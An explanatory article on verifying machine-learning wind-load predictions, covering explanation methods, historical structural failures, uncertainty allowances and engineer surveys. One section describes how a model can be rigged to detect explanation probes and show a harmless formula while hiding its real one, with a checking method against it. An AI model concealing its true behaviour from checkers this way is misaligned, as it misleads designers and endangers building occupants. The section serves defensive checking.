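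The best-documented failure of the first test concerns ground movement rather than loads. In *Explainable AI models for predicting liquefaction-induced lateral spreading*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2024) studied lateral spreading in the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. Lateral spreading happens when shaking makes wet soil behave like a liquid and the ground slides sideways. They trained an XGBoost model on data from 6,505 sites to predict whether the ground had moved more than 0.3 metres. The inputs were distance to the river, slope, elevation, groundwater depth and peak ground acceleration, which measures the strength of the shaking as a fraction of gravity (g). The model classified 84% of the test sites correctly.

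Stronger shaking should make spreading more likely. SHAP ranked shaking as the most influential input, but often gave its effect the wrong sign. At a site with 0.532 g, shaking contributed −2.05, which divides the predicted odds of spreading by about eight. At another with 0.376 g, it contributed +1.29, which more than triples the odds.

Hsiao and colleagues traced the negative values to the training data, where 83% of the sites above 0.52 g had not spread. One large group of strongly shaken sites stood on high ground, far from the river. All the records come from a single earthquake, so the strength of shaking also partly indicates a site's location. The explanation therefore matched the model, and the model matched the data, but the data did not isolate the physical effect of shaking. For a stronger earthquake, this model could rate a riverside site as safer than before. A load model could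 similarly predict less suction in a stronger wind if its windiest records came from sheltered buildings.

Their explanation of the positive values is less convincing. In the training data, 46% of the sites between 0.370 and 0.375 g had spread, compared with 42% of all sites. That difference is too small to explain a tripling of the odds.

Some of the labels are doubtful too. In one area, the dataset records spreading at 77% of the sites, based on movement measured by comparing overhead images. A New Zealand database based on ground cracks reports no apparent sideways movement there, and no explanation method can show which record is right.

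The same study contains predictions that were wrong for sensible reasons. At one site the model put the chance of spreading at 16%, mainly because the river was 2,104 metres away. Most engineers would accept that reason, but the ground had moved 0.388 metres. The dataset measured distance to the Avon River and ignored the smaller Shirley stream, and the model's missed cases in that area line up along the stream. (Spreading beside small streams was otherwise rare, so the stream may not be the whole story.)

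A second version of the model also used soil measurements. At a site 99 metres from the river, these indicated clay, which resists liquefaction. The model gave more weight to the clay than to the river and wrongly predicted that the site would not spread. The simpler model, without the soil data, had correctly predicted that it would. A designer who checked only the reasons would have accepted both wrong predictions.

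### Using a second method and other reference data

An engineer who has several explanations may be tempted to keep the one that fits mechanics best, but passing the first test then shows little. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that data scientists do something similar. They interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. In a separate study, the researchers showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons people gave were that one explanation fitted intuition better. About another third concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently it came out.

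The interviewees cared about which inputs came top, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all thought the sizes of the importance values were not comparable between methods. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. Four measure the fraction of the top few inputs that both methods list, and the fractions that also match in rank, in sign, or in both. The other two compare how the methods order any inputs the user selects, one by rank correlation and the other by the fraction of pairs in the same order. Suppose one method's top three inputs for a roof corner are location, wind angle and density, and another's are wind angle, location and height. They share two inputs out of three, for a score of 0.67, but no input has the same rank in both lists, so the rank score is zero.

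Six explanation methods often disagreed when researchers applied them to models trained on four datasets, and the disagreement tended to be worse with more inputs. On a dataset with only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. But four of the methods need a model whose output changes smoothly, so of the six, only LIME and SHAP can be compared on XGBoost or a random forest.

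LIME and SHAP can differ without either being wrong, because LIME estimates a local rate of change, while SHAP divides the difference from the average prediction among the inputs. With a single input, the Shapley value is the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose a model predicts a suction of 1.8 when the neighbouring building is 10 metres away, and its average prediction is 1.2. The distance then has a Shapley value of +0.6 whether the predicted suction at 12 metres is 2.0 or 1.6, even though suction rises with distance in the first case and falls in the second.

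Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Their theorem covers SHAP and any other method with two properties. The shares must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, and if the model is a sum of one-input functions, each input's share must depend only on its own function. Such shares depend on how the model behaves far from the case being explained, where a flexible model can do almost anything. Any behaviour near the case can therefore occur with any share. A user who sees only an input's share can do no better than guess whether raising that input would raise the prediction, and even a share of zero does not show that the input has no effect.

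A theorem about every possible model may reveal little about the models people train, so the paper also reports experiments on eight datasets. SHAP performed close to random guessing on almost all of them, while LIME and simpler methods sometimes did much better on tables of numbers. These experiments used neural networks, and the theorem assumes a model whose output can follow sloping lines, whereas a tree model's output changes in steps. Neither result applies exactly to XGBoost, though the example with the neighbouring building does.

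They propose running the model many times. For ten inputs, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of cases where a 5% change in an input changes the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The calculation assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change. A small trained model can complete that many runs in seconds. This supports clause 4 of the specimen requirement, under which the checker reruns the model with the neighbour moved.

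Changing the reference dataset can also legitimately reverse the sign of an input's Shapley value. If a model adds 0.5 for each unit of an input, the input's Shapley value is 0.5 × (its value − its average in the reference dataset). At a value of 2, an average of 1 gives +0.5 and an average of 3 gives −0.5. The designer should choose a reference dataset that suits the question, such as other roof corners if the question is why this corner is worse than most. A reversal counts as a failure only if the change in the average does not explain it.

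*Interpretable machine learning for predicting the bearing capacity of double shear-bolted connections* (Kookalani, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) uses 443 tests of bolted joints between steel plates to compare three ways of explaining one boosted-tree model: SHAP, partial dependence and accumulated local effects. The model predicts capacity, not load. All three methods show capacity rising with the distance from the bolts to the end of the plate, which makes sense because there is more steel to tear through.

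The three explanation methods give different results for bolt spacing along the direction of the load. Partial dependence gives a U-shaped curve, accumulated local effects give a moderate rise with a dip in the middle, and SHAP shows almost no effect until the spacing is wide. All three show capacity rising at the widest spacings, but according to the study's design advice, very wide spacing markedly reduces capacity. That advice follows contour plots of a separately fitted formula. Several of these plots also show capacity rising with the number of bolt rows, whereas all three explanation methods show it falling. An engineer could reasonably use the result for end distance, but should not use this model to choose spacing or the number of bolt rows until someone resolves the contradiction.

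*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a training method that addresses such conflicts by letting developers control how much explanation methods disagree. This would weaken the test for a checker, because agreement that a developer has trained into the model is poor evidence that the explanation is right.

### Changing the inputs slightly

A surveyor may get a building's orientation wrong by a degree or two, and a neighbouring building may end up a metre from where the plans show it. The explanation should stay much the same under errors of this size. In the earlier two-input example, the −3.0 at the roof corner was the sum of the average, −1.15, and shares of −1.25 for location and −0.60 for wind angle. Suppose that turning the wind by 2° gives a prediction of −2.9, with −0.50 for location and −1.25 for angle. The load has barely changed, but the main reason for it has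 switched from location to wind angle, so the designer has no stable reason to write down.

If the prediction itself jumps, the fault is in the model, not the explanation. With LIME, the checker should first repeat the explanation on unchanged inputs, because LIME uses random samples and its results can vary between runs.

A poor model can also pass this test because the changes in input are too small. A tree model trained on the 2022 wind-tunnel records, whose wind angles are 22.5° apart, normally returns exactly the same prediction and shares at 0° and 2°. The checker should therefore also try changes large enough to reach the next value in the training data.

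### Retraining when inputs move together

Retraining matters most when two inputs carry nearly the same information. Let u be the height of the neighbouring building and w its width, each divided by its average, so that both have an average of 1. Suppose that every neighbour in the training data has u equal to w. Two training runs produce these invented formulas for the size of the suction coefficient:

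height model: suction = 1.0 + 0.5u

width model: suction = 1.0 + 0.5w

| | Height model | Width model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction at u = 2, w = 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Credit to height | 0.5 | 0 |
| Credit to width | 0 | 0.5 |
| Prediction at u = 2, w = 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The two models agree on every record in the training data, so no accuracy test on similar records can separate them. A designer who has only the height model would write that tall neighbours increase suction, and one who has only the width model would write that wide neighbours do. Each explanation is correct for its own model. If the neighbour is a slender tower, twice the average height but of average width, the width model predicts a quarter less suction than the height model, and the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

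The credits in the table come from the version of SHAP that varies each unknown input independently. Another version fills in only values that occur together in the data. In that version, knowing the width reveals the height, so the height model's expected output reaches 2.0 as soon as either input is known. Averaging the two orders gives each input 0.25, so width receives half the credit even though the formula does not contain it. The July 2026 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* still lists correlated inputs among the limitations of Shapley values and notes that the choice of version substantially changes the shares.

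*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) states the problem as a theorem about rankings. A user might want a ranking to reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair of inputs in order. No ranking can do all three if equally good models rank height and width in opposite orders. A ranking that reflects the model must change when retraining produces the other model, and one that never changes must either misdescribe some of the models or declare a tie. This example already contains the theorem's argument, so readers need little trust in the paper to accept the theorem. The paper also reports a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% of which had unstable rankings. A proof-checking program has verified the mathematics but cannot verify the survey, and the paper is a preprint by independent researchers.

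The type of model also affects how credit is split between correlated inputs. In boosted trees such as XGBoost, whichever input enters the first tree leaves less for the other to explain, so the credit concentrates on one of them. For two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of about five to one under idealised conditions, and a lower ratio after correcting for real models. A random forest builds its trees separately and tends to share the credit more evenly.

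They recommend checking for instability with five models and, if it appears, averaging the explanations of at least 25. In the example, averaging gives height and width 0.25 each, which correctly reflects that the data cannot distinguish between them. Averaging does not establish the correct load, however. The average of the two models' predictions for the slender tower is 1.75, but the data support that figure no better than 1.5 or 2.0.

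For a wind model, the supplier should change the seed and leave out different buildings in each training run, because a new seed alone will reproduce the same model if the training program does no random sampling. If the credit for each of two inputs varies between runs but their total stays the same, the designer can report the total, here 0.5 for the size of the neighbour. This is a fair explanation for a neighbour whose proportions resemble those in the data, but not for the tower.

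### Removing the top-ranked input

The quick form of the last test keeps the trained model and replaces the top-ranked input with other values from the records. In the height model, reducing u from 2 to its average of 1 lowers the prediction from 2.0 to 1.5, which is the full 0.5 that SHAP attributed to height. The checker should try several values, because one replacement may give the same output by chance. If none changes the prediction much, the explanation does not match the model and the designer should discard it.

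The slow form of the test is to retrain the model without the input. Hooker and colleagues proposed a version called Remove and Retrain. Krishna and colleagues point out that users often lack the model access it requires. If accuracy hardly falls after retraining, as might happen with the overlapping measures of shaking in the bridge example, another input carries the same information, and the explanation of the original model may still be right.

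The Christchurch study shows how credit shifts to other inputs when a correlated input is removed, although Hsiao and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked inputs, not the highest. Adding four soil measurements had lowered test accuracy from 84.2% to 82.8%. When the researchers dropped both measures of soil strength and the slope of the ground, accuracy rose to 85.5%. At one site on dense sand, the contribution credited to soil type changed from −0.56 to −1.8.

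Soil strength had ranked low partly because soil type already carried much of the same information. In Christchurch, the sandiest soils in the data also tended to be dense, and dense sand resists liquefaction. The reduced model could therefore learn to associate sand with safety. Elsewhere, it could wrongly predict that loose sand, which liquefies easily, is safe, with an explanation that again lists sand as the reason. Hsiao and colleagues warn that the model may not transfer to other sites because it relies on this local correlation. An engineer should not delete an input with a known physical role just because its Shapley values are small.

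### Models built to produce innocent explanations

The tests so far assume that nobody has designed the model to pass them. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer can design such a model. Both methods run the model on artificial variations of real cases. A developer can add a step that detects these variations and sends them to a harmless formula, while real cases go to the formula the developer wants to hide. The explanation then describes the harmless formula. A supplier could in principle use this to conceal a blanket reduction in predicted suction that makes its clients' cladding cheaper. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such models.

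The same weakness can also distort an explanation made in good faith. If every neighbouring building in the training data is as wide as it is high, many of the artificial variations are slender towers or long low sheds, and the data don't constrain the model's predictions for them. SHAP still averages those predictions into the explanation.

A checker can guard against both problems by comparing the model's predictions for pairs of real buildings from the wind-tunnel records that differ mainly in one input, such as the distance to the neighbouring building. If the explanation attributes a large effect to that distance but the model predicts nearly the same suction for both buildings in every pair, the designer should ask the supplier why before using the explanation.

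## Checking the predicted load by independent means

An explanation can pass all five tests even when the predicted load is wrong, for example because faulty sensors halved every measurement. To catch such an error, the checker has to estimate the load by a method that shares as little as possible with the model, such as a hand calculation, the design code, measurements from a building, a model trained on other data or a wind-tunnel test.

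The best-documented lessons about unchecked computer output come from two failures with older structural software, neither of which involved machine learning. Most of the errors concerned the structure's internal forces or capacity, and only one concerned a load.

### Sleipner A and the Hartford roof

The Norwegian gas platform Sleipner A was designed to stand on a concrete base of 24 hollow cells. On 23 August 1991, the builders were lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger when a wall cracked, and the base sank within 18 minutes. The wall belonged to a tricell, a small triangular gap where three cells meet. The gap was open at the top and full of seawater, which pressed outwards on its walls.

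Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reports the platform owner's findings. The designers had divided the base into 23,000 elements and calculated the forces in each by computer. Where the wall failed, the calculated shear forces were only 53% of the correct values. The reinforcement was also badly detailed, and few people had independently evaluated the computer's results. According to Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), the builder's own investigation reached the same main conclusion, and full-scale tests of eight sections confirmed it.

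An engineer can find that shear force in one line, because each end of the wall carries half the water pressure on it:

shear at each end = ½ × pressure × span

*The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, uses a simplified wall that spans 5 metres. The real wall failed under about 65 metres of water, a pressure of roughly 650 kPa. At that pressure, the formula gives about 1,600 kilonewtons for each metre of the wall's height, and 53% of that is about 860 kilonewtons. NAFEMS notes that the formula is exact for shear and that the original engineers apparently never did this check.

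*Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) explains that the engineers did do other checks by hand, at critical locations listed by the software. The software left the ends of the tricell walls off the list because it underestimated the shear and overestimated the strength there. Clause 4 of the specimen requirement has the same weakness, since the checker looks only at the panels where the model predicts the highest suction. The checker should also look at panels chosen from knowledge of wind, such as those at corners, along edges and beside the gap between the buildings.

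Correct forces might not have saved the platform. The wall needed to withstand 105 metres of water for a safety factor of 1.5, and under the Norwegian code's shear rules, it was predicted to fail at 120 metres. If that prediction used the correct shear, an engineer who corrected the forces and applied the code would still have passed the wall. Statoil's investigators also concluded that the joint needed a separate analysis regardless of the forces. For the replacement, the engineers returned to slide-rule methods and designed all of it by hand before the new computer results arrived.

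The other failure was the roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut, a steel frame of 91 by 110 metres. It collapsed under snow on 18 January 1978, a few hours after 5,000 basketball fans had left. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) draws on the report by Lev Zetlin Associates, which investigated for the city. The designers' computer model left out the secondary bracing members and applied the roof loads only at the main joints, so it could not show that the bars in the top layer would bend and buckle.

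The designers had also assumed that the frame weighed 18 psf, when it weighed 23. Anyone could have found this mistake by adding up the weights on the steel list.

Once the frame was on its supports, it deflected twice as much as the computer had predicted, which was a clearer warning. The engineers replied that such differences were to be expected. ASCE (2020) records that an inspection agency had already reported excessive deflections while the frame was on the ground. The city also waived the outside review it usually required for projects of this size.

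Investigators disagreed about how the collapse began. Zetlin's firm blamed sideways buckling of the top bars, Loomis, Loomis and colleagues thought it more likely that bars had twisted, and a consultant for the architect's insurer blamed a weld. Whichever explanation is right, the deflection was a reason to distrust the computer model. Loomis and colleagues also used it as evidence that bars had twisted.

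### Hand calculations, limiting cases and the code

No one-line formula gives the suction under a vortex at a roof corner. A checker can still catch large errors by running the model on cases where the answer is known:

- **Stopped air.** Air that comes to rest against a wall exerts the full reference pressure, a coefficient of 1.0. If a model predicts an average coefficient of +1.6, either the prediction is wrong or the reference pressure belongs to a slower wind than the one hitting the wall.
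- **A distant neighbour.** As the checker moves the neighbouring building away, the prediction should settle at the value for a building standing alone.
- **Mirror images.** If the building and its surroundings are symmetrical, winds from 30° left and 30° right should give mirrored pressures. Any difference is model error, and the checker has found it without a single measurement.
- **The total.** Pressures multiplied by their areas and added up over the walls should come close to the overall wind force from a separate calculation.

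The checker should also calculate the code load for the same panel, but this gives only a rough comparison. ASCE 7-22 has two quite different methods for calculating the wind load on a main frame. *Assessment of the main wind force resisting system provisions of ASCE/SEI 7-22* (Kopp, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares both with wind-tunnel data for 50 building shapes. One method uses a single set of coefficients for low-rise buildings, regardless of their height, width or depth. According to *Methodology for obtaining aerodynamic coefficients for unified wind loading provisions* (Guo et al., 2025), many low-rise buildings have loads distinctly different from those this method gives.

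Errors can be larger for cladding loads. NIST compared ASCE 7-10 with wind-tunnel records for two low-rise buildings and found that the standard understated suction on gable roofs by factors of 1.3 to 2.5. NIST calls for more data before drawing firm conclusions. The two later editions of the standard revised the roof pressures, so these factors may no longer apply.

The checker should not reject a prediction just because it is 40% above the code value, since it may be right. If a prediction is 40% below the code value, the checker needs a physical reason for the difference, such as shelter, and somebody has to confirm that the shelter will last.

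### Comparison with measured buildings

Engineers can test a pressure coefficient in an ordinary gale, without waiting for the design storm. Dividing the measured pressure by the reference pressure largely removes the effect of wind speed, at least on buildings with sharp edges, where the flow breaks away at the same place in any strong wind. Researchers have fitted pressure taps to a few full-size structures for this purpose, including a six-metre cube at Silsoe in England and a small metal building at Texas Tech University.

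Clause 5 of the specimen already requires the test buildings to be kept out of the training data, but they should also resemble the design. A low cube in open farmland is a poor test of a model for high-rise cladding. Many designs will have no suitable measured building, so the comparison will have to use wind-tunnel records of similar shapes.

### Testing whether the case lies in the training range

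Round structures are harder, because the point where air leaves a curved surface depends on the structure's size and the wind speed. Engineers combine these in the Reynolds number, which is the wind speed times the diameter, divided by the kinematic viscosity of air (about 0.000015 m²/s). *Predicting wind pressures around circular cylinders using machine learning techniques* (2019) covers models trained on Reynolds numbers from 10,000 to 1 million. A chimney 5 metres across in a 30 m/s wind has a Reynolds number of 30 × 5 / 0.000015, or 10 million. The models can return a coefficient for this chimney, but its Reynolds number is ten times the highest in their training data. The paper acknowledges this gap, which includes most real chimneys and cooling towers.

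A range test starts by comparing each input with the lowest and highest values in the training data. This catches the chimney but misses unusual combinations of values. The slender tower from the earlier example, with twice the average height but average width, is within both ranges, even though the training data contains nothing like it.

To find such cases, the checker can measure the distance from the design to the nearest training record:

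distance = smallest value of √( Σ [ (design input − record input) / spread of that input ]² )

The sum covers all the inputs, and dividing by the spread puts metres and degrees on a common scale. Suppose height equals width in every record, with both increasing in steps of 0.1, and both inputs have a spread of 1. Neighbouring records are then 0.14 apart. The tower is at (2, 1), and its nearest record, at (1.5, 1.5), is 0.71 away, or five times the spacing.

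The reported accuracy does not apply to a design that is further from the training records than nearly all the buildings on which the developer tested the model. This measure of distance is crude because it treats all inputs as equally important, so an engineer may want to give more weight to wind angle at a corner.

The distance also cannot account for anything that is not an input. The cylinder models have no input for surface roughness, although roughness significantly affects the pressures. A rough brick chimney and a polished tube of the same size would get the same predictions and distances. The checker can find this kind of gap only by reading how the developer collected the data.

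### A second model, a chatbot or a wind tunnel

A second model is a good check if its errors are independent of the first model's. Suppose two models each have a typical error of 0.25 in the coefficient. If their errors are independent, their predictions should typically differ by about 0.35 (√2 × 0.25). If the predictions usually agree to within 0.05, the two models almost certainly have the same errors, perhaps because both developers used the same wind-tunnel database. Close agreement is then weak evidence that either load is right.

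The Institution of Structural Engineers raises the same concern in *Calculation models*, its guidance on using large language models for engineering calculations. It says such models "cannot currently be relied upon as independent checkers" because they lack the experience and judgement to recognise subtle but serious errors. The guidance's rules follow the check categories in the Design Manual for Roads and Bridges, the British standard for motorways and trunk roads. These range from category 0, where a colleague in the design team can do the check, to category 3, where a separate organisation must do it.

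| Category | Language model in design | Language model in the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | The designer may use it to tidy text and to look for gaps in their own reasoning | A competent chartered or licensed engineer must check the work and accept responsibility for it |
| 2 and 3 | The handover documents must name the model | The checker should not use the same model, or any tool built on it |

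The rule for Categories 2 and 3 is stricter than it looks because many firms' in-house assistants are commercial models under another name. A designer and a checker at different companies may be using the same model without knowing it. The Institution expects companies to find out which model their tools are built on.

The Institution also tells engineers not to let a language model do the arithmetic. It bases this advice partly on a chatbot's own account, from June 2025, of how reliable chatbots are, which is weak evidence because such models describe their own workings badly. The advice also looks dated because newer models can run their calculations as code. The case for separate models is stronger because it does not depend on arithmetic. Two copies of one model can misread the same clause in the same way.

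When the load predictor is a trained model, clause 4 of the specimen requires the check to use separate data as well, because an XGBoost model and a neural network trained on readings from the same faulty pressure taps will both reproduce the error.

A wind-tunnel test of the actual building and its neighbours avoids this problem. It costs more and takes longer than the other checks, so a firm may keep it for cases where those checks disagree. American laboratories can follow ASCE's *Wind Tunnel Testing for Buildings and Other Structures* (2021), which sets minimum requirements for conducting and interpreting the tests, but there is no equivalent standard for trained load predictors.

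### Scatter, ignorance and the size of the allowance

Even a good model will be somewhat wrong, and the designer needs to know by how much. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true value with a stated frequency, such as 95 times in 100. For suction on cladding, only the high end of the range is dangerous, so the designer needs a one-sided limit that the true suction should exceed no more than 5 times in 100.

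The interval can be wide for two reasons. Scatter (aleatoric uncertainty) is variation that remains when all the inputs are fixed, such as the difference in the worst gust between two runs of the same test. Ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) comes from what the model failed to learn because the data were thin or the training was poor. More data will reduce ignorance but not scatter. A designer who knows that ignorance is the larger part therefore has a reason to pay for a wind-tunnel test, but if the uncertainty is mostly scatter, the designer can only allow for it.

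Sapkota, Li and Li (2026), in *Variational LSTM with Augmented Inputs*, separate the two in a neural network that stands in for a slow simulation. The network predicts how structures respond to wind and earthquakes, not the loads on them. One of their structures is a 150-metre, 37-storey steel frame in wind strong enough to permanently deform some of its steel. They trained the network on 750 simulations and tested it on 200 others.

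To represent scatter, they gave the network many different wind records and random values for damping, which controls how quickly the swaying dies away. To estimate ignorance, they used Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats the prediction with a different random selection of connections into the network's last layer switched off each time. Each connection has a 20% chance of being switched off. If the data determine the answer well, the repeated predictions should be close together.

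The predicted sway of the frame matched the simulation almost exactly. Sapkota and colleagues then used the sway to calculate the strain in a ground-floor column, but this result was much less certain because small errors in the sway cause large errors in the strain. A designer who had seen only the accuracy of the sway would have trusted the strain too much.

These intervals are less reliable than the label "95%" suggests. Sapkota and colleagues do not report how often the intervals contained the simulated value, and the width depends partly on the 20% they chose. The test cases also came from the same simulation as the training data, so the intervals do not account for any error in the simulation.

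The simplest way to turn an error into an allowance is to assume that errors follow a normal distribution. Suppose a model predicts a suction coefficient of −3.0 and the reference pressure is 0.9 kPa, so the predicted pressure is −3.0 × 0.9 = −2.7 kPa. The root-mean-square error for peak suction in the 2022 wind-tunnel study was 0.25, which corresponds to 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 kPa here. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie below the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations, so the allowance is 1.645 × 0.225 = 0.37 kPa.

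| Assumption | Allowance (kPa) | Pressure (kPa) |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction is exact | 0 | −2.70 |
| Typical error of 0.25 at every tap, 95% limit | 0.37 | −3.07 |
| The true suction is 20% above this prediction | 0.54 | −3.24 |
| Typical error of 20% at roof corners, 95% limit | 0.89 | −3.59 |

The value −3.24 results from one error of a size that was common in that study. It is not a limit, but it is already worse than the supposed 95% limit of −3.07, which suggests that 0.25 is too small for a roof corner.

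An overall error averages over every tap on the building, and most taps are in calmer places than the corners. If a tenth of the taps were near corners and had a typical error of 0.6, and the rest had a typical error of 0.17, the overall error would be 0.25. Tree models also tend to underestimate the worst suctions, because each prediction averages training records that include milder ones, so a corner error is more likely to be on the dangerous side.

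Suction at a corner also fluctuates strongly, and models often predict fluctuations less accurately than averages. *Investigation of wind pressures on tall building under interference effects* (2019) compares four models with wind-tunnel measurements on the walls of a tall building. In one case, the models predicted the average pressures well over most of the walls, but only one of the four predicted the fluctuations as well. The designer should therefore ask the supplier for the error at roof corners on buildings outside the training data, and use that error in the calculation.

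Even −3.59 kPa is not a design load, because it applies to a point rather than a panel's whole area and leaves out the pressure inside the building, which may add to it. The designer must also find out which wind speed the coefficient is based on. Wind-tunnel databases often use the mean wind, but ASCE 7 uses a three-second gust. In open country the gust is about 1.5 times as fast as the hourly mean, so its pressure is about 2.3 times as high, and an engineer who mixes the two will get the load wrong by that factor. A coefficient of −3.0 based on the mean wind is equivalent to about −1.3 based on the gust.

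ASCE 7-22 puts most of the safety margin in the wind speed, which for an ordinary building is one expected about once in 700 years. Under the Eurocodes, the designer normally starts from a 50-year wind and multiplies the load by 1.5, which would turn −3.07 kPa into −4.6 kPa. That factor does not replace the allowance in the table, because code writers chose the factor for loads calculated by accepted methods, and a model with larger errors would use up part of the margin.

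### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the bell curve with the errors that the model has actually made. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) notes that the method makes no assumption about the distribution of the data or the structure of the model, so it works for XGBoost as well as for a neural network. The common version, split conformal prediction, takes four steps:

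1. Set aside n measured cases that played no part in training.
2. For each case, subtract the predicted suction from the measured suction. A positive result is a shortfall.
3. Sort the results from smallest to largest and take number k, where k = (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up.
4. Add that value to the suction predicted for the new case.

With 99 cases, k is 95. If the 95th value is 0.55 (an invented figure), the coefficient goes from −3.0 to −3.55 and the pressure becomes about −3.20 kPa.

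The method's coverage guarantee is that the true suction will be no worse than the adjusted prediction in at least 95% of new cases. This holds if the new case is the same sort of case as the 99, because its shortfall is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list and so has a 95% chance of being among the first 95.

The guarantee requires at least 19 cases. With fewer, k is larger than n, so no shortfall can be used as the allowance and the method must allow any suction at all, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows. With exactly 19, the allowance is the largest shortfall. There is a 14% chance (0.9^19) that all 19 shortfalls fall within the lowest 90% of possible errors. Coverage would then be below 90%, and the designer would have no way of knowing.

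The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If 5% of the taps are at roof corners, the limit could be too low at every corner and still hold for 95% of taps. *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026), a chemistry paper, states that no conformal method can guarantee coverage for a particular input without further assumptions. One remedy is to calibrate on corners alone, which gives a guarantee for corners but needs at least 19 of them.

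Another remedy is to divide each error by an estimate of the typical error at that point, so that the allowance is larger where the model is usually less accurate. *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) does this for surface pressures on cars. The method should give corners a larger allowance, but the guarantee still holds only on average over all points.

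The most important assumption behind the phrase "the same sort of case" is what statisticians call exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of the calibration cases and the new case doesn't depend on their order. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives an example in which conditions drift over time and coverage falls far below its 90% target for a long stretch. The paper's alternative method keeps roughly the intended coverage in that example, and the paper also calculates how much a given departure from exchangeability can reduce coverage.

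For wind loads, the usual mistake is to count taps instead of buildings. The 256 taps on a model building share the same walls, neighbours and wind, so they provide far fewer than 256 independent tests of how well the AI will predict loads on another building. The 2022 study held out five test cases. The largest of their five worst shortfalls could support a guarantee with a probability of at most 5/6, or 83%. Even that would apply only to buildings of the same shape, and the way the researchers chose the test cases weakens it further.

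A supplier who offers a "guaranteed 95% interval" should have to state how many separate buildings the interval is based on and how those buildings resemble the one being designed.

### The floor under wind-tunnel loads

American engineers already have a rule for loads that come out lower than the code's. ASCE 7-16 sets a floor under the results of wind-tunnel tests. The overall load on the main frame may not be less than 80% of the code load. Cladding pressures may not be less than 80% of the code pressure for the middle zone of the wall or roof. (Engineers who work to another edition should confirm the percentages there.)

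The floor drops to 50% for the frame and 65% for cladding if no particular neighbouring building influences the result, or if the laboratory also tests without such neighbours and includes those results. The floor therefore mainly guards against relying on shelter that may not last. AI predictions carry the same risk.

A checker can apply the floor to AI predictions in minutes without understanding the model, but it is too weak to copy unchanged. The cladding floor is based on the code's value for the middle of the roof, even for a panel at the corner. If the code gave −1.5 kPa in the middle and −3.5 kPa at the corner (invented figures), the floor at the corner would be only −1.2 kPa, so a model that halved the corner suction to −1.75 kPa would pass.

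The code value may also be too low. On NIST's figures for gable roofs under ASCE 7-10, a floor of 80% of the code suction would have been about 32% to 62% of the suction implied by the wind-tunnel records. A neighbouring building can also raise the suction above the code value, and predicting that increase is one of the main reasons for using a model. A floor below the code value does not ensure that the prediction includes it.

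The 20% reduction is also easier to justify for wind-tunnel laboratories, because they measure a scale model of the actual building and have a published standard to follow, while an AI predictor estimates the load from other buildings. A fairer minimum for AI predictions would be the full code pressure for the panel's own zone, and a designer who wanted to go lower would need a wind-tunnel test. The client would lose any cladding savings based on the predictor alone, but could still use it to find panels where the code load is too low.

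## Deciding whether to accept the prediction

A designer who has tested the explanation and obtained a second load still has to decide what to do with the prediction. Relying on it too much is dangerous, but rejecting a good prediction can also waste money, or leave a roof too weak if the code load used instead is lower. Surveys record what engineers say they do with AI output, but nearly all the experiments on what people actually do when software gives them reasons were done in other professions.

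### What engineers say about using AI

*A Transformative Era*, from the American National Council of Structural Engineers Associations (NCSEA), reports on a survey of the profession. Almost 30% of respondents use AI tools weekly or daily, for tasks such as administration and design optimization. About 67% would be interested in adopting AI if they had the right tools and training, and 85% called transparency a key area to address. Only about 26% said their organizations had a formal AI policy. NCSEA's summary gives no sample size, and none of its figures concern loads.

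Omni Calculator's *86% of Engineers in the US Are Using AI* (2026) covers 402 engineers and engineering students from several disciplines. Of these, 6% trust AI results without hesitation, 89% only after checking them, and 5% not at all. To check a technical result, 52% do a quick calculation by hand and 29% turn to textbooks and manuals. Omni Calculator publishes online calculators, so it has an interest in the finding that engineers check AI by calculating.

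Reported rates of AI use vary too much to average. The Engineering Management Institute's *The Present & Future of Work in Engineering & Architecture* (2026) puts use at 88% among more than 300 engineers, architects and others in construction, with 21% using AI daily. A survey by Bluebeam, a construction-software company, found only 27% using it, but its respondents included project managers as well as engineers (reported by ASCE, 2025). Differences in the surveys' questions probably explain part of the gap. Global Construction Review's *What construction firms really think about AI* criticises one survey's category for firms "actively investigating/piloting" AI because it could include a firm where someone had only looked it up. In RICS's *Artificial intelligence in construction report*, 7% of respondents were unsure whether their own organisation used AI, and RICS suggests that unlabelled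 AI inside ordinary software may be one reason.

### Why engineers hold back

An explanation can help only an engineer who holds back because the model is opaque. The surveys give more support to other reasons.

Poor accuracy is the best-documented concern. When Omni Calculator asked about future concerns, 85% of respondents chose accuracy and reliability, 59% data privacy, and 53% ethical or safety risks. Only 9% thought AI improves accuracy, while 71% said it saves time. Omni Calculator calls the "black box" nature of AI its biggest challenge, but this is the company's own interpretation, because opacity is not among the concerns it lists.

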